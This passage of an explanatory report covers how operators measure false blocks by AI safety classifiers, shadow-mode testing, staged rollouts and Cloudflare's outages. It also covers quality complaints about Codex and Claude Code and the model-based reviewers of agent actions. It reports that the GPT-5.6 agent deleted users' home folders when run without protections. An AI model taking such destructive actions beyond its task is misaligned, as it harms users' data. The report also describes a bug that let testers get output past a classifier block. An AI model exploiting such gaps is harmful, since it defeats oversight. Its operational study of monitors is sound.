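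The two-stage design reduces false blocks compared with letting the lighter check refuse queries itself, but barely reduces them compared with running the heavier check on everything. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, and the first two-stage version refused 0.036%. The two-stage design mainly reduced the computation needed, although part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

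Another limitation of two-stage checking is that the second check, which takes more compute, runs only on content the first check flags, so it cannot correct the first check's misses. For the first two-stage version, the researchers set the first check to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second check. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar system in which a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology.

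### Running a control in shadow mode

Test sets are a poor guide to how often a control will refuse queries in an operator's own traffic. Anthropic set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, respectively. Shadow mode lets an operator measure the production rate before the control affects any users.

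For each request, the operator should log the classifier's score, the decision it would have made, its version and threshold, and the time it took. The operator should also log the session, the type of user and what the existing control did, and, if privacy rules allow, keep the text of flagged exchanges for reviewers. The score matters more than the decision, because the operator can't tell from yes-or-no decisions alone what a different threshold would have done.

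Suppose a control flags 5,000 of 10 million queries in shadow mode. Reviewers read a random 400 and judge 340, or 85%, to be legitimate. The usual 95% interval for that share is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is 0.85 and n is 400, so the interval is 85% plus or minus 3.5 points. Across all 5,000 flags, that is an estimated 4,250 false blocks (range 4,075 to 4,425), or about 0.043% of queries (range 0.041% to 0.044%).

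Differences in reviewers' judgement can shift the estimate by more than this margin. If a stricter team decided that 40 of the 340 queries judged legitimate were harmful, the estimate would fall to 3,750, well outside the range. Two people should therefore judge at least part of the sample independently. The formula also assumes that flags are independent, so an operator with a few users who trigger many flags should sample users first. Operators should also review small specialist groups separately. If only 50 of the 5,000 flags came from chemists, a random sample of 400 would include about four of them, but reviewers could easily read all 50.

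Once the scores are saved, the operator can test other thresholds without rerunning the control. The following figures are for a hypothetical case in which reviewers have sampled the flags at each threshold.

| Threshold | Queries flagged | Estimated false blocks | Estimated harmful queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 12,000 | 11,200 | 800 |

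Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 19 false blocks for each extra harmful query caught. Lowering it again to 0.7 adds 139. An operator might accept the first change and reject the second, depending on how dangerous the queries are.

Anthropic used a similar procedure on test data for the January 2025 version, but set limits on false blocks first. It then tried combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most harmful prompts within those limits. One limit allowed the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

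Stored data often can't support replay at a lower threshold, for two reasons. If the operator ran the control at a threshold of 0.8 and saved only flagged queries, it can replay 0.9 but not 0.7, because it has no record of queries that scored between 0.7 and 0.8. With two-stage checking, the second classifier, which uses more compute, has no score for anything the first check cleared. To replay a lower threshold for the first check, the operator has to run the second classifier on stored text or collect new data.

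### Detect-only settings in commercial products

Companies that use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services can do much of this without building a classifier. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for AI applications, has a detect mode that reports what a filter finds without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a violence filter at high strength, which would block text even if it detects violence with only low confidence. With the action set to "NONE", the log records the detection and its confidence, but the user still gets the answer. The operator can lower the strength, repeat the test and turn on blocking once the results look right.

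In June 2026, Amazon added a detect-only service that returns numeric scores, so operators can apply their own thresholds. Operators can call it at any step of an agent's work, and their own software decides whether to block, pass, retry or log (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). An operator could keep enforcing its existing filter while using this service to test a stricter one on the same text.

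Microsoft's Azure filters can label content without blocking it. The labels give the content's category, its severity from safe to high, and whether the service filtered it, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. The "Annotate only" setting turns off blocking but keeps the labels, though Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* says operators need approval to use it. An operator that blocks only medium- and high-severity content may not need that setting to test a stricter filter, because Azure can still label low-severity content and the operator can count how much more the stricter filter would block.

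These settings show what a filter would do, but the operator still has to save the results and find out which flags are wrong.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Users still get their answers in shadow mode, so a false-block rate of 0.04% doesn't show how they would react to being blocked. They might succeed on their second attempt, or they might complain or cancel their accounts. The operator needs a canary to find out. The number of blocks may also change under enforcement. In shadow mode, a conversation that a block would have ended continues and may collect more flags, while an enforced block may prompt the user to try several new wordings.

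Shadow mode may also fail to measure the delay that enforcement would add. Many operators will prefer to send the classifier a copy of each request and return the answer without waiting, so that a slow or broken classifier cannot affect users. The log then shows how long the classifier took, but not how much longer users would have waited or what would have happened if the classifier had failed to respond. The operator can make the product wait for the classifier and then ignore its decision. This measures the delay, but users experience it.

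A new control also doesn't prevent any harm while it runs in shadow mode. When tightening an existing control, the operator should keep enforcing the old version during the test. If there is no old version and the possible harm is severe, the operator may have to enforce a broad control immediately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and test narrower versions in shadow mode.

Shadow mode does not test the software that carries out a block. While invited outsiders were testing Anthropic's prototype, a bug in that software let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow log would have recorded this as a success, because the classifier had made the right decision.

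## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025: protective changes that reached everyone at once

A bug in the software around a safety control can also take down the whole product. This happened twice in late 2025 at Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. In November, the fault involved a machine-learning model that scores requests before a website answers them, much as a classifier scores messages to a chatbot. In December, it involved a firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks.

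### The oversized file of 18 November

Cloudflare's bot detector estimates how likely each request is to come from a person. It relies on a file of "features", the request traits it bases this estimate on. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the detector could adapt to new bots.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the November outage to a change in permissions on the database that produced the file. The change put duplicate features in the file. The detector normally used about 60 features and could hold at most 200, but the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which is inconsistent with these counts, because doubling 60 gives only about 120.) The oversized file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, and visitors got an error page.

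An automated test detected the problem within minutes, but engineers took another two hours to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first only part of it produced bad files. The network recovered whenever it received a good file and failed again at the next bad one, which made engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time.

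A comparison group of servers still using the old file would probably have shortened the search. An attack would have affected both groups, while a bad file would have caused errors only on the servers that had it.

### The disabled test tool of 5 December

That week, the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. They rated it 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. According to TechInformed (2025), Cloudflare had already released firewall rules to block attacks that used the flaw. It then began raising the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

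That change went out gradually. But engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this triggered a years-old bug in the older proxy. The firewall skipped the test rules as intended, then failed when it looked for their results.

| Event (UTC) | 18 November | 5 December |
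|---|---|---|
| Change | 11:05 | 08:47 |
| First errors | 11:20 or 11:28 | 08:47 |
| First automated alert | 11:31 | 08:50 |
| Engineers confident of the cause | 13:37 | Time not published |
| Start of the fix | 14:24 | 09:11 |
| Main recovery | 14:30 | 09:12 |
| Full recovery | 17:06 | 09:12 |

Cloudflare gives both start times for November in the same report. It later put the length of that outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but its own timeline shows that most traffic took about three hours to recover. As service recovered, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

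The December outage affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Almost every request to their sites failed, so about 28% of all requests to Cloudflare probably failed.

### Wrong blocks without server errors

In November, Cloudflare was moving customers from the older proxy to the newer one, and the same bad file affected the two differently. The older proxy kept handling requests without crashing but gave each one a bot score of zero.

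Customers use these scores to decide whom to let in. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, real scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and zero means that the detector has not computed a score. Cloudflare's *Bot signals* classifies anything from 2 to 29 as probably a bot. A firewall rule that simply blocked every score below 30 would have blocked everyone.

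Suppose such a website gets 10,000 visits an hour, 7,000 from people and 3,000 from bots, and the detector normally tells them apart perfectly. On the newer proxy, the fault would produce 10,000 server errors an hour, which any error-rate monitor would catch. On the older one, it would block all 10,000 visits, including the 7,000 from people, without producing any server errors, so a monitor that counts only server errors would not detect the problem.

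Cloudflare says customers with rules against bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", but it doesn't say how many visitors those rules turned away. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside network-monitoring service, recorded the outage as a wave of server errors from about 11:30.

Other measures would have revealed the fault on the older proxy. The share of requests with a score of zero would have jumped to 100%, and in the example the block rate would have risen from 30% to 100%. A bot attack can also raise the block rate, but operators could tell an attack from the fault by comparing servers that had the old file with servers that had the new one.

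Error rates can also mislead an operator during a repair. At 13:05, Cloudflare switched two of its own services to an earlier version of the proxy, which reduced their errors even though that version had the fault too. If an operator did this for a website that blocks visitors with low scores, the website's error rate would fall while its visitors remained locked out. The same could happen on a chatbot if a broken classifier scored every request as dangerous and the chatbot refused them all.

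### Why the changes skipped the stages

Cloudflare already released software in stages. According to *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published after the second outage, new software goes first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a check fails, the system automatically restores the previous version. But Cloudflare did not stage changes to configuration, the settings and data that tell the software how to behave. It sent them everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to attacks.

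Cloudflare made parts of both changes gradually, but not the parts that caused the outages. In November, it updated the database in steps, but each bad file went to the whole network. In December, it raised the inspection limit in stages but turned off the test tool everywhere at once.

A gate, a condition that must hold before a change reaches more users, could have limited the damage. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives an example from Cloudflare's software releases, where server errors must stay below 0.1% of requests over ten minutes.

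If Cloudflare had first turned off the test tool for a representative 1% of traffic, about 28% of requests in this canary would have failed. With steady traffic and almost no earlier errors, the canary's ten-minute error rate would have passed 0.1% after about two seconds. Collecting the data would have taken longer, but even a five-minute run would have caused only about 1/500 as many failed requests as the real outage.

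The operator would have to measure the canary separately, as in Google's example. Across the whole network, the same failures would have made up 0.28% of requests, and the ten-minute rate would have taken more than three and a half minutes to pass 0.1%. If the canary had received only 0.1% of traffic, the network-wide rate would never have reached the limit.

The canary also needs to include every version of the software in use. A canary on the newer proxy would have missed the December fault, which affected only the older one. In November, a canary on the older proxy would have passed an error-rate gate even though the firewall was blocking visitors.

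A ten-minute check is also too slow for a file that changes every five minutes. A simpler check that counted the features in each file and rejected any file with more than 200 could have stopped the November file before it reached any traffic.

Operators can test their checks on past outages. Brahmbhatt and colleagues describe how Cloudflare replays data from past incidents to see how quickly its checks would have reacted.

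### Releasing a control during an attack

The argument for skipping stages is that attackers act quickly once a flaw becomes public. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the example of a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Attempts to exploit the flaw rose sharply soon after it was announced, and Cloudflare quickly sent out a firewall rule to protect customers who had not yet updated their software.

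But Graham-Cumming was explaining how this speed had caused another outage. Cloudflare had released a firewall rule worldwide in "simulate" mode, its name for shadow mode. The rule could not block anyone, but servers still had to run it on real traffic, and it used so much processing power that Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes. The rule was not urgent, but the company's procedure let all firewall rules skip the staged rollout.

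Testing a change on a small share of traffic for even a few minutes can catch failures this severe. In 2019 and in December 2025, the first alert came about three minutes after the change. In November, it came three minutes after the later of the two reported start times. A five-minute test would probably have caught all three faults, provided it included vulnerable servers and Cloudflare measured that traffic separately.

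Cloudflare handled 476 requests to change its firewall rules in the 60 days before its 2019 outage. A five-minute stage for each would have added almost 40 hours of delay in total, but each delay would have postponed only one change while the existing rules kept working. Even five minutes may be too long if attackers are already exploiting a flaw across many websites. When Cloudflare promised in 2019 to release firewall rules in stages, it kept an exception for active attacks.

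That exception would not have justified either release in 2025. The November file was a routine update. In December, the firewall rules against the React flaw were already in place, and Cloudflare says the test tool had no effect on customer traffic, so the company could have turned the tool off more slowly. Cloudflare accepts in its plan that near-instant release is "rarely necessary".

A five-minute stage would still miss a small rise in false blocks, so the operator needs to keep comparing the groups after an urgent release, or at least review a sample of blocks.

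### Failing open and failing closed

When a control breaks, the product can fail closed, which stops traffic, or fail open, which lets traffic pass unchecked. In November, Cloudflare's bot detector unintentionally failed closed on the newer proxy. Cloudflare later concluded that it should have let the traffic through, because admitting some bots is better than taking websites offline.

Failing open has drawbacks too. To end the 2019 outage, Cloudflare turned off its managed firewall rules worldwide at 14:07 and restored them at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, customers had to rely on Cloudflare's other protections.

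In November, the older proxy failed open by letting requests continue without real scores, but a customer's rule could treat the missing score as a very low one and block the visitor. A control that fails open needs a separate label for "not checked", and every rule that uses its scores needs an instruction for that case.

Whether a control on an AI product should fail open or fail closed depends on the harm it prevents. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the working control makes about 56 false blocks for each harmful request it catches. If it fails closed, the product blocks about 111,000 legitimate requests for each harmful request the control would have caught. Only preventing very severe harm could justify that. But if attackers notice that a control has failed open, harmful requests may become much more common. An operator could instead use a fallback for all requests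 until the control works again.

Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", meaning it keeps using the last version that worked. An old file would miss some new bots, but the detector would still score everyone. An AI operator can likewise keep the previous version of a classifier ready. This helps with a bad update, but not if the servers that run the classifier are down.

Staff also need a way to turn off a broken control without relying on that control. In November, Cloudflare's login page used one of the company's own bot-checking products, which the outage had disabled, so many customers could not log in to change their settings. In 2019, engineers proposed at 14:02 to turn off the firewall rules but could not do it until 14:07, partly because the outage had broken their own login system.

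### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's plan promised staged releases for configuration by the end of March 2026. Before then, a change made under the plan caused another outage. The change, introduced on 20 February, was an automated task to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a bug made the task start removing every address that customers had brought to the service.

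The task withdrew blocks of addresses gradually, and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The slow pace limited the damage, but no automatic check had stopped the task. Cloudflare said it would add a "circuit breaker" to halt changes made too quickly or too widely.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, declared the programme complete. Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages, but also that work on resilience is "never truly done". A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically reverses the changes if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, which implies that some still do.

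The bot detector should now reject a file it cannot read and keep using the old one. If it has no old file, it should let traffic through without checking it for bots. Cloudflare says the new system would catch a repeat of the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

That is plausible for crashes, which are easy to detect. Cloudflare does not say whether the system would detect a bot detector that gave every visitor a score of zero. Under its plan, each team chooses the measures for judging whether a release has succeeded, so catching this fault would depend on whether the bot-detection team tracks scores and blocks as well as errors.

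Later incidents are a poor test of the new system. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a June hardware failure that caused errors for about 20 minutes, but only for traffic through Dallas. On 3 September, IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) reported a surge of complaints on Downdetector, a website where people report outages. Cloudflare said its services were working normally. The number of complaints alone doesn't show whether the problem was elsewhere on the internet or Cloudflare's monitoring missed it.

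## Complaints about Codex and Claude Code: declines the dashboards did not explain

A surge in complaints is hard to interpret when the operator's own measures look normal. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this with their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI investigated a reported decline in Codex in October 2025, and Anthropic investigated one in Claude Code in spring 2026. Neither company traced the decline to a safety control, so the two cases are evidence only about how to detect and trace a problem. In February 2026, a safety control did cause complaints by sending some Codex users' requests to a weaker model without notice.

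### OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the company's main product measures showed any immediate sign of a decline. OpenAI still assigned a small team to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

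OpenAI first made complaints easier to trace. A new version of Codex's feedback command asked users to choose a category, such as a bug or a bad result, and describe what had happened. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, but that number doesn't reliably show how common the problems were, because OpenAI was also encouraging people to use the command.

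OpenAI then reduced the variation between users' software by moving all its staff to the same setup as customers and removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, so two people with the same complaint may be running quite different software.

Users commonly complained that tasks were taking much longer, even though OpenAI's latency figures had improved. Some of the conversations they submitted showed why. When a command timed out, the model sometimes tried again with a longer time limit. Suppose a task needs 20 responses from the model and each takes 10 seconds, for a total of 200 seconds. If each response now takes 9 seconds, latency has improved by 10%. But if the model also waits through three failed attempts at a command, lasting 30, 60 and 120 seconds, the task takes 390 seconds. An operator that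 measures only response time would conclude that the product had become faster, so it also needs to measure how long whole tasks take.

Other complaints concerned compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used the feature. Comparing old and new versions of the software could miss this kind of decline, because the new version might do as well as the old one on similar sessions while more sessions had enough compactions for both to do badly.

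The team also found a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believes it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected task failed, detecting the fall in overall completion would probably take hundreds of thousands of sessions per group. But a single user could show the fault exactly by sending in an English answer that ends in Korean.

To look for causes that users could not see, OpenAI trained models to predict whether people kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on details such as the software version, time of day and hardware. A link between hardware and retention could be misleading, for example if some machines handled more traffic at busy times, so OpenAI also tested each type of hardware directly. It found slight problems with some older machines and removed those machines.

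Web search and two months of prompt changes had not contributed to the decline. The team also reviewed more than 100 code changes again and found two extra line breaks in the requests sent to the model, but these made no difference. Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints and attributes them to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

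The investigation also missed at least one fault, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by outside developer johnzfitch. A security measure in a version released on 1 October had removed settings that some programs use to find shared code libraries. Those programs still ran but used slower substitutes. In his test, a mathematical task took about 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and says OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

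This measure protected the Codex program itself and did not limit what the AI could do, but a safety control could cause similar hidden damage. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onward, and the fault began in 0.43, so the tests covered affected versions, but probably not on computers with the settings that exposed the fault.

### The silent switch to GPT-5.2

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced new checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that automated monitors might affect developers who did security work while the company adjusted the monitors. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

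OpenAI started using this fallback before most users could see when it happened. When that page was written, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program told users about a switch. OpenAI said it would add notices to its other Codex products "in the next few days".

In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a Codex user on the Pro plan reported that the tool had become much slower during the afternoon of 12 February and felt different. The user then turned on Codex's detailed logs, which list the model that produced each completed response. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the logs listed GPT-5.2 for a response from 20:41 UTC.

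The symptoms alone could not have established this. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, another user estimated that the new model itself was three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day demand was the cause. Users who suspect a fallback therefore need to see which model answered their request.

An operator can run the same check on all its traffic by measuring how often responses come from a model other than the one the user chose. A sudden rise in this fallback rate would have been visible even if no users had complained.

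A bug reportedly caused the monitors to flag some people wrongly, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it. *Cyber Safety* does not mention the bug, how long it lasted or what share of users it affected. The page says OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that is a forecast for the whole system, not a measure of the bug's effect. The *Ask HN* user later reported another switch, despite having completed OpenAI's identity check. The log entry is not enough to tell whether the bug had returned or the monitors were working as designed.

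The monitors flagged whole accounts, which made mistakes harder to recognise. A developer whose security work triggered a flag could later get the weaker model while changing the colours on a web page. A reviewer who read only the later request would see no reason for the switch, so reviewers also need to see the activity that triggered the flag. One mistaken flag can also affect hundreds of requests. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

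According to the forum discussion, OpenAI said developers using GPT-5.3-Codex through its API would instead get an error with the code "cyber_policy" if it suspended their access. An error disrupts work more than a silent fallback, but the developer knows what has happened and the operator can count the errors. Hidden safeguards were later an issue with Claude Fable 5 too.

OpenAI's later system for GPT-5.6 is more visible to users. According to an OpenAI help page, Codex shows a message while it runs an extra safety check and may let the user retry with a faster but less capable model. The page says this control will not switch models silently. The checks can still apply temporarily to every request from an account, including requests unrelated to security or biology, and a thumbs-down on one response does not immediately remove them.

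### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. Its account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces them to three product changes rather than to the models themselves. The changes were meant to reduce delays, costs or wordiness.

| Change | In force | Sessions affected | How long Anthropic took to act |
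|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those that used the default | Reversed after 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those left idle for over an hour | Over a week to find and confirm, fixed after 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Reversed after 4 days |

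The overlap made the complaints confusing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic says the reports were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic's tests did detect that the first change, which made medium effort the default, caused the model to perform slightly worse. The model also answered much faster, and Anthropic thought users would prefer that. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users left it on medium. This was weak evidence that they liked it, because many people never change a default. The tests could estimate the loss in quality but not whether users would accept it.

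The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it on every later turn, so the model lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Tests on fresh sessions would not have triggered the bug, and Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch it. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

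The same bug probably also caused complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because deleting the reasoning prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing stored work from earlier requests. An operator that sorted complaints only by symptom might have assigned the complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits to different teams, although both probably had the same cause.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change.

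A decline of that size is easy to miss. Detecting a fall in completion from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per version, by the sample-size formula, and many coding tests contain only a few hundred. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed. If only one of many tests shows a drop, an operator should repeat that test, because the drop may be due to chance.

Anthropic now plans to test every change to its instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually and observe them for longer. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. Both companies had relied partly on their staff to notice problems, and OpenAI also decided that its staff needed to use the customers' version.

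### Tracing a complaint to a control

Both companies said detailed user reports helped them find faults. To use complaints about a safety control in the same way, an operator needs to know what the control did in the user's session. Its software should automatically tag each complaint with the session identifier, the control's version, the user group, the model the user chose and the model that answered, so that users don't have to find these details themselves.

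Vague complaints are hard to use. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person asks whether there is an outage, another says Codex gets stuck on simple tasks, and a third writes only "Me too". These replies could describe three different faults. On its help page, OpenAI now asks people who report repeated mistaken blocks to include the exact message, the model, the product, the time and time zone, and the request identifier if they have it.

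Once complaints include these details, the operator can compare versions. Suppose it randomly gives half its users a stricter control and runs that control in shadow mode for the other half. In a week with a million sessions in each group, 45 people in the first group complain and 15 in the second. The earlier test for complaint counts gives E of about 61, above the alarm level of 20. The stricter control probably increased complaints, but it could have done so by blocking people or by slowing everyone down.

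Next, the operator matches each complaint to its session and checks whether the stricter control flagged it.

| Stricter control | Complaints from flagged sessions | Complaints from other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | 24 in 5,000 | 21 in 995,000 |
| Shadow mode | 1 in 5,000 | 14 in 995,000 |

Of the 30 extra complaints, 23 came from flagged sessions, so blocks are the likely cause. The other 7 could easily be due to chance. If most of the extra complaints had come from unflagged sessions, the operator would need to look for delays, crashes or an unrelated change.

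The comparison with flagged sessions in shadow mode matters because people who trigger a security classifier may complain more for other reasons, such as using the product for longer or attempting harder tasks. Comparing flagged and unflagged sessions only where the control is enforced would mix these differences with the effect of the block. If a control flags whole accounts, the operator should compare accounts instead of sessions.

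The operator then tries to reproduce the fault under the same conditions. For Anthropic's bug, that meant leaving a session idle for more than an hour. For an account-level flag, it may mean using a test account with similar recent activity. One normal result does not disprove a complaint, because a language model's output varies between attempts. If a fault appears in 20% of attempts, there is about an 11% chance that it will not appear in any of ten attempts.

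Finally, the operator switches off one change at a time and keeps everything else the same. To keep real users protected, it can test a safety control on recorded requests or isolated test accounts, or restore the control's previous version instead of switching it off. If the problem disappears only when the stricter control is off, and returns when it is back on, the operator has strong evidence that the control is the cause.

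Testing changes one at a time can fail when they affect one another. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter replies did harm in combination with other instructions, and its display change hid the reasoning bug. If two changes overlap, the operator should test all four combinations of on and off. Ten changes produce too many combinations to test fully, so the operator should start with the versions that appear most often in complaints.

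### How many people a complaint represents

Most people who have a problem never report it. An operator can estimate how many people a control wrongly blocked by dividing the number of complaints by the share of wrongly blocked users who complain:

people affected = complaints ÷ reporting rate

Forty complaints imply about 2,000 affected users if 2% of those affected complain, and about 8,000 if only 0.5% do. Chance adds some uncertainty to these estimates, but the unknown reporting rate adds more.

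The operator can estimate the share of wrongly blocked users who complain by reviewing a random sample of the users whom the control blocked. If the review suggests that the control wrongly blocked 4,000 people in a week, and 40 of them complained, the reporting rate is 1%. This rate may change the next week, particularly if the operator adds a notice or makes complaining easier. A notice that tells users about a fallback could therefore increase complaints while improving the product.

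Publicity can have the same effect. If a news story raises the reporting rate from 0.5% to 2%, complaints from 2,000 wrongly blocked people will rise from 10 to 40, even though no more people have had a problem. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that Anthropic encouraged speculation by not explaining the problems sooner. Speculation plausibly brought in more complaints too, but Anthropic's account does not estimate how many. But Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the high volume of complaints was "grounded in real problems".

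Comparing randomly assigned groups helps because publicity usually affects both. If publicity doubles the complaints in the earlier example, the totals become 90 and 30, and the ratio is still three to one. But the statistical evidence will look stronger than it should, because complaints prompted by the same story are not independent. The comparison also becomes less reliable if users can tell which version they have and expect one to be worse.

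Once people know about a control, they may also blame it for unrelated faults. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user had been unable to get the new model in the online version of Codex for three days. Another user blamed OpenAI's identity check, but in a further reply a user pointed out that the model was available in the command-line program. The thread does not establish the cause.

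Even accurate complaint counts are a poor way to decide which problem to fix first. In this hypothetical product, the number of complaints equals the number of people affected multiplied by the share who report the problem.

| Problem | People affected | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower answers | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Unannounced fallback | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Deleted personal files | 10 | 50% | 5 |

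Ranking problems by number of complaints puts slow answers first, although the fallback affects twice as many people and lost files may harm each person far more. Few people complain about the fallback because most do not know about it.

OpenAI received "a handful of reports" in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Investigators found that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections. The model sometimes tried to create a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Those few reports were enough to reveal the pattern, and a fault this severe needs investigation long before the complaint rate passes any general threshold.

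## Action reviewers in coding agents: what a wrong block costs a task

Some people run Codex without its usual protections because, with them on, it stops too often to ask for permission. Auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex reduce these interruptions by having a model, instead of the user, approve or deny the agent's actions. When the model denies an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. A false block may therefore delay the task only briefly, but it may also end it.

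Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most prompts therefore delay work the user would have allowed anyway, and a reviewer that makes some mistakes can still be much less disruptive than the prompts. But an operator that tightens a reviewer should compare it with the previous version, because almost any version would seem less disruptive than constant prompts.

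### Two samples with different denominators

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 tool calls that its employees had made in Claude Code. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. Its quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, but a slower check cleared most of those. If nearly all the calls were benign, the slower check reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40. The 95% interval for the final rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, or wider if the blocks came from a few sessions.

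OpenAI's figures also come from its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an "illustrative" snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking for permission. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

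| Product and event | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, benign action blocked | About 40 | About 10,000 benign actions | 0.4% |
| Codex, action denied | 7 | 720 reviewed actions | 0.97% |
| Codex, action denied | 7 | 10,000 actions of all kinds | 0.07% |
| Codex, stopped to ask the user | 3 | 10,000 actions of all kinds | 0.03% |

The data don't show whether Codex or Claude Code blocks actions more often. Codex's apparent rate is either a sixth of Claude Code's or more than twice as high, depending on which row one picks. Anthropic counted only benign actions, while OpenAI's seven denials may include some that were correct. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include those that skip the reviewer, such as file reads.

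OpenAI has a little more evidence on whether the denials were wrong. It reports that, in a sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that staff had approved themselves. Many of the remaining 0.9% may have been false blocks. But Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people approve commands they don't understand, so a user's approval doesn't prove an action was safe.

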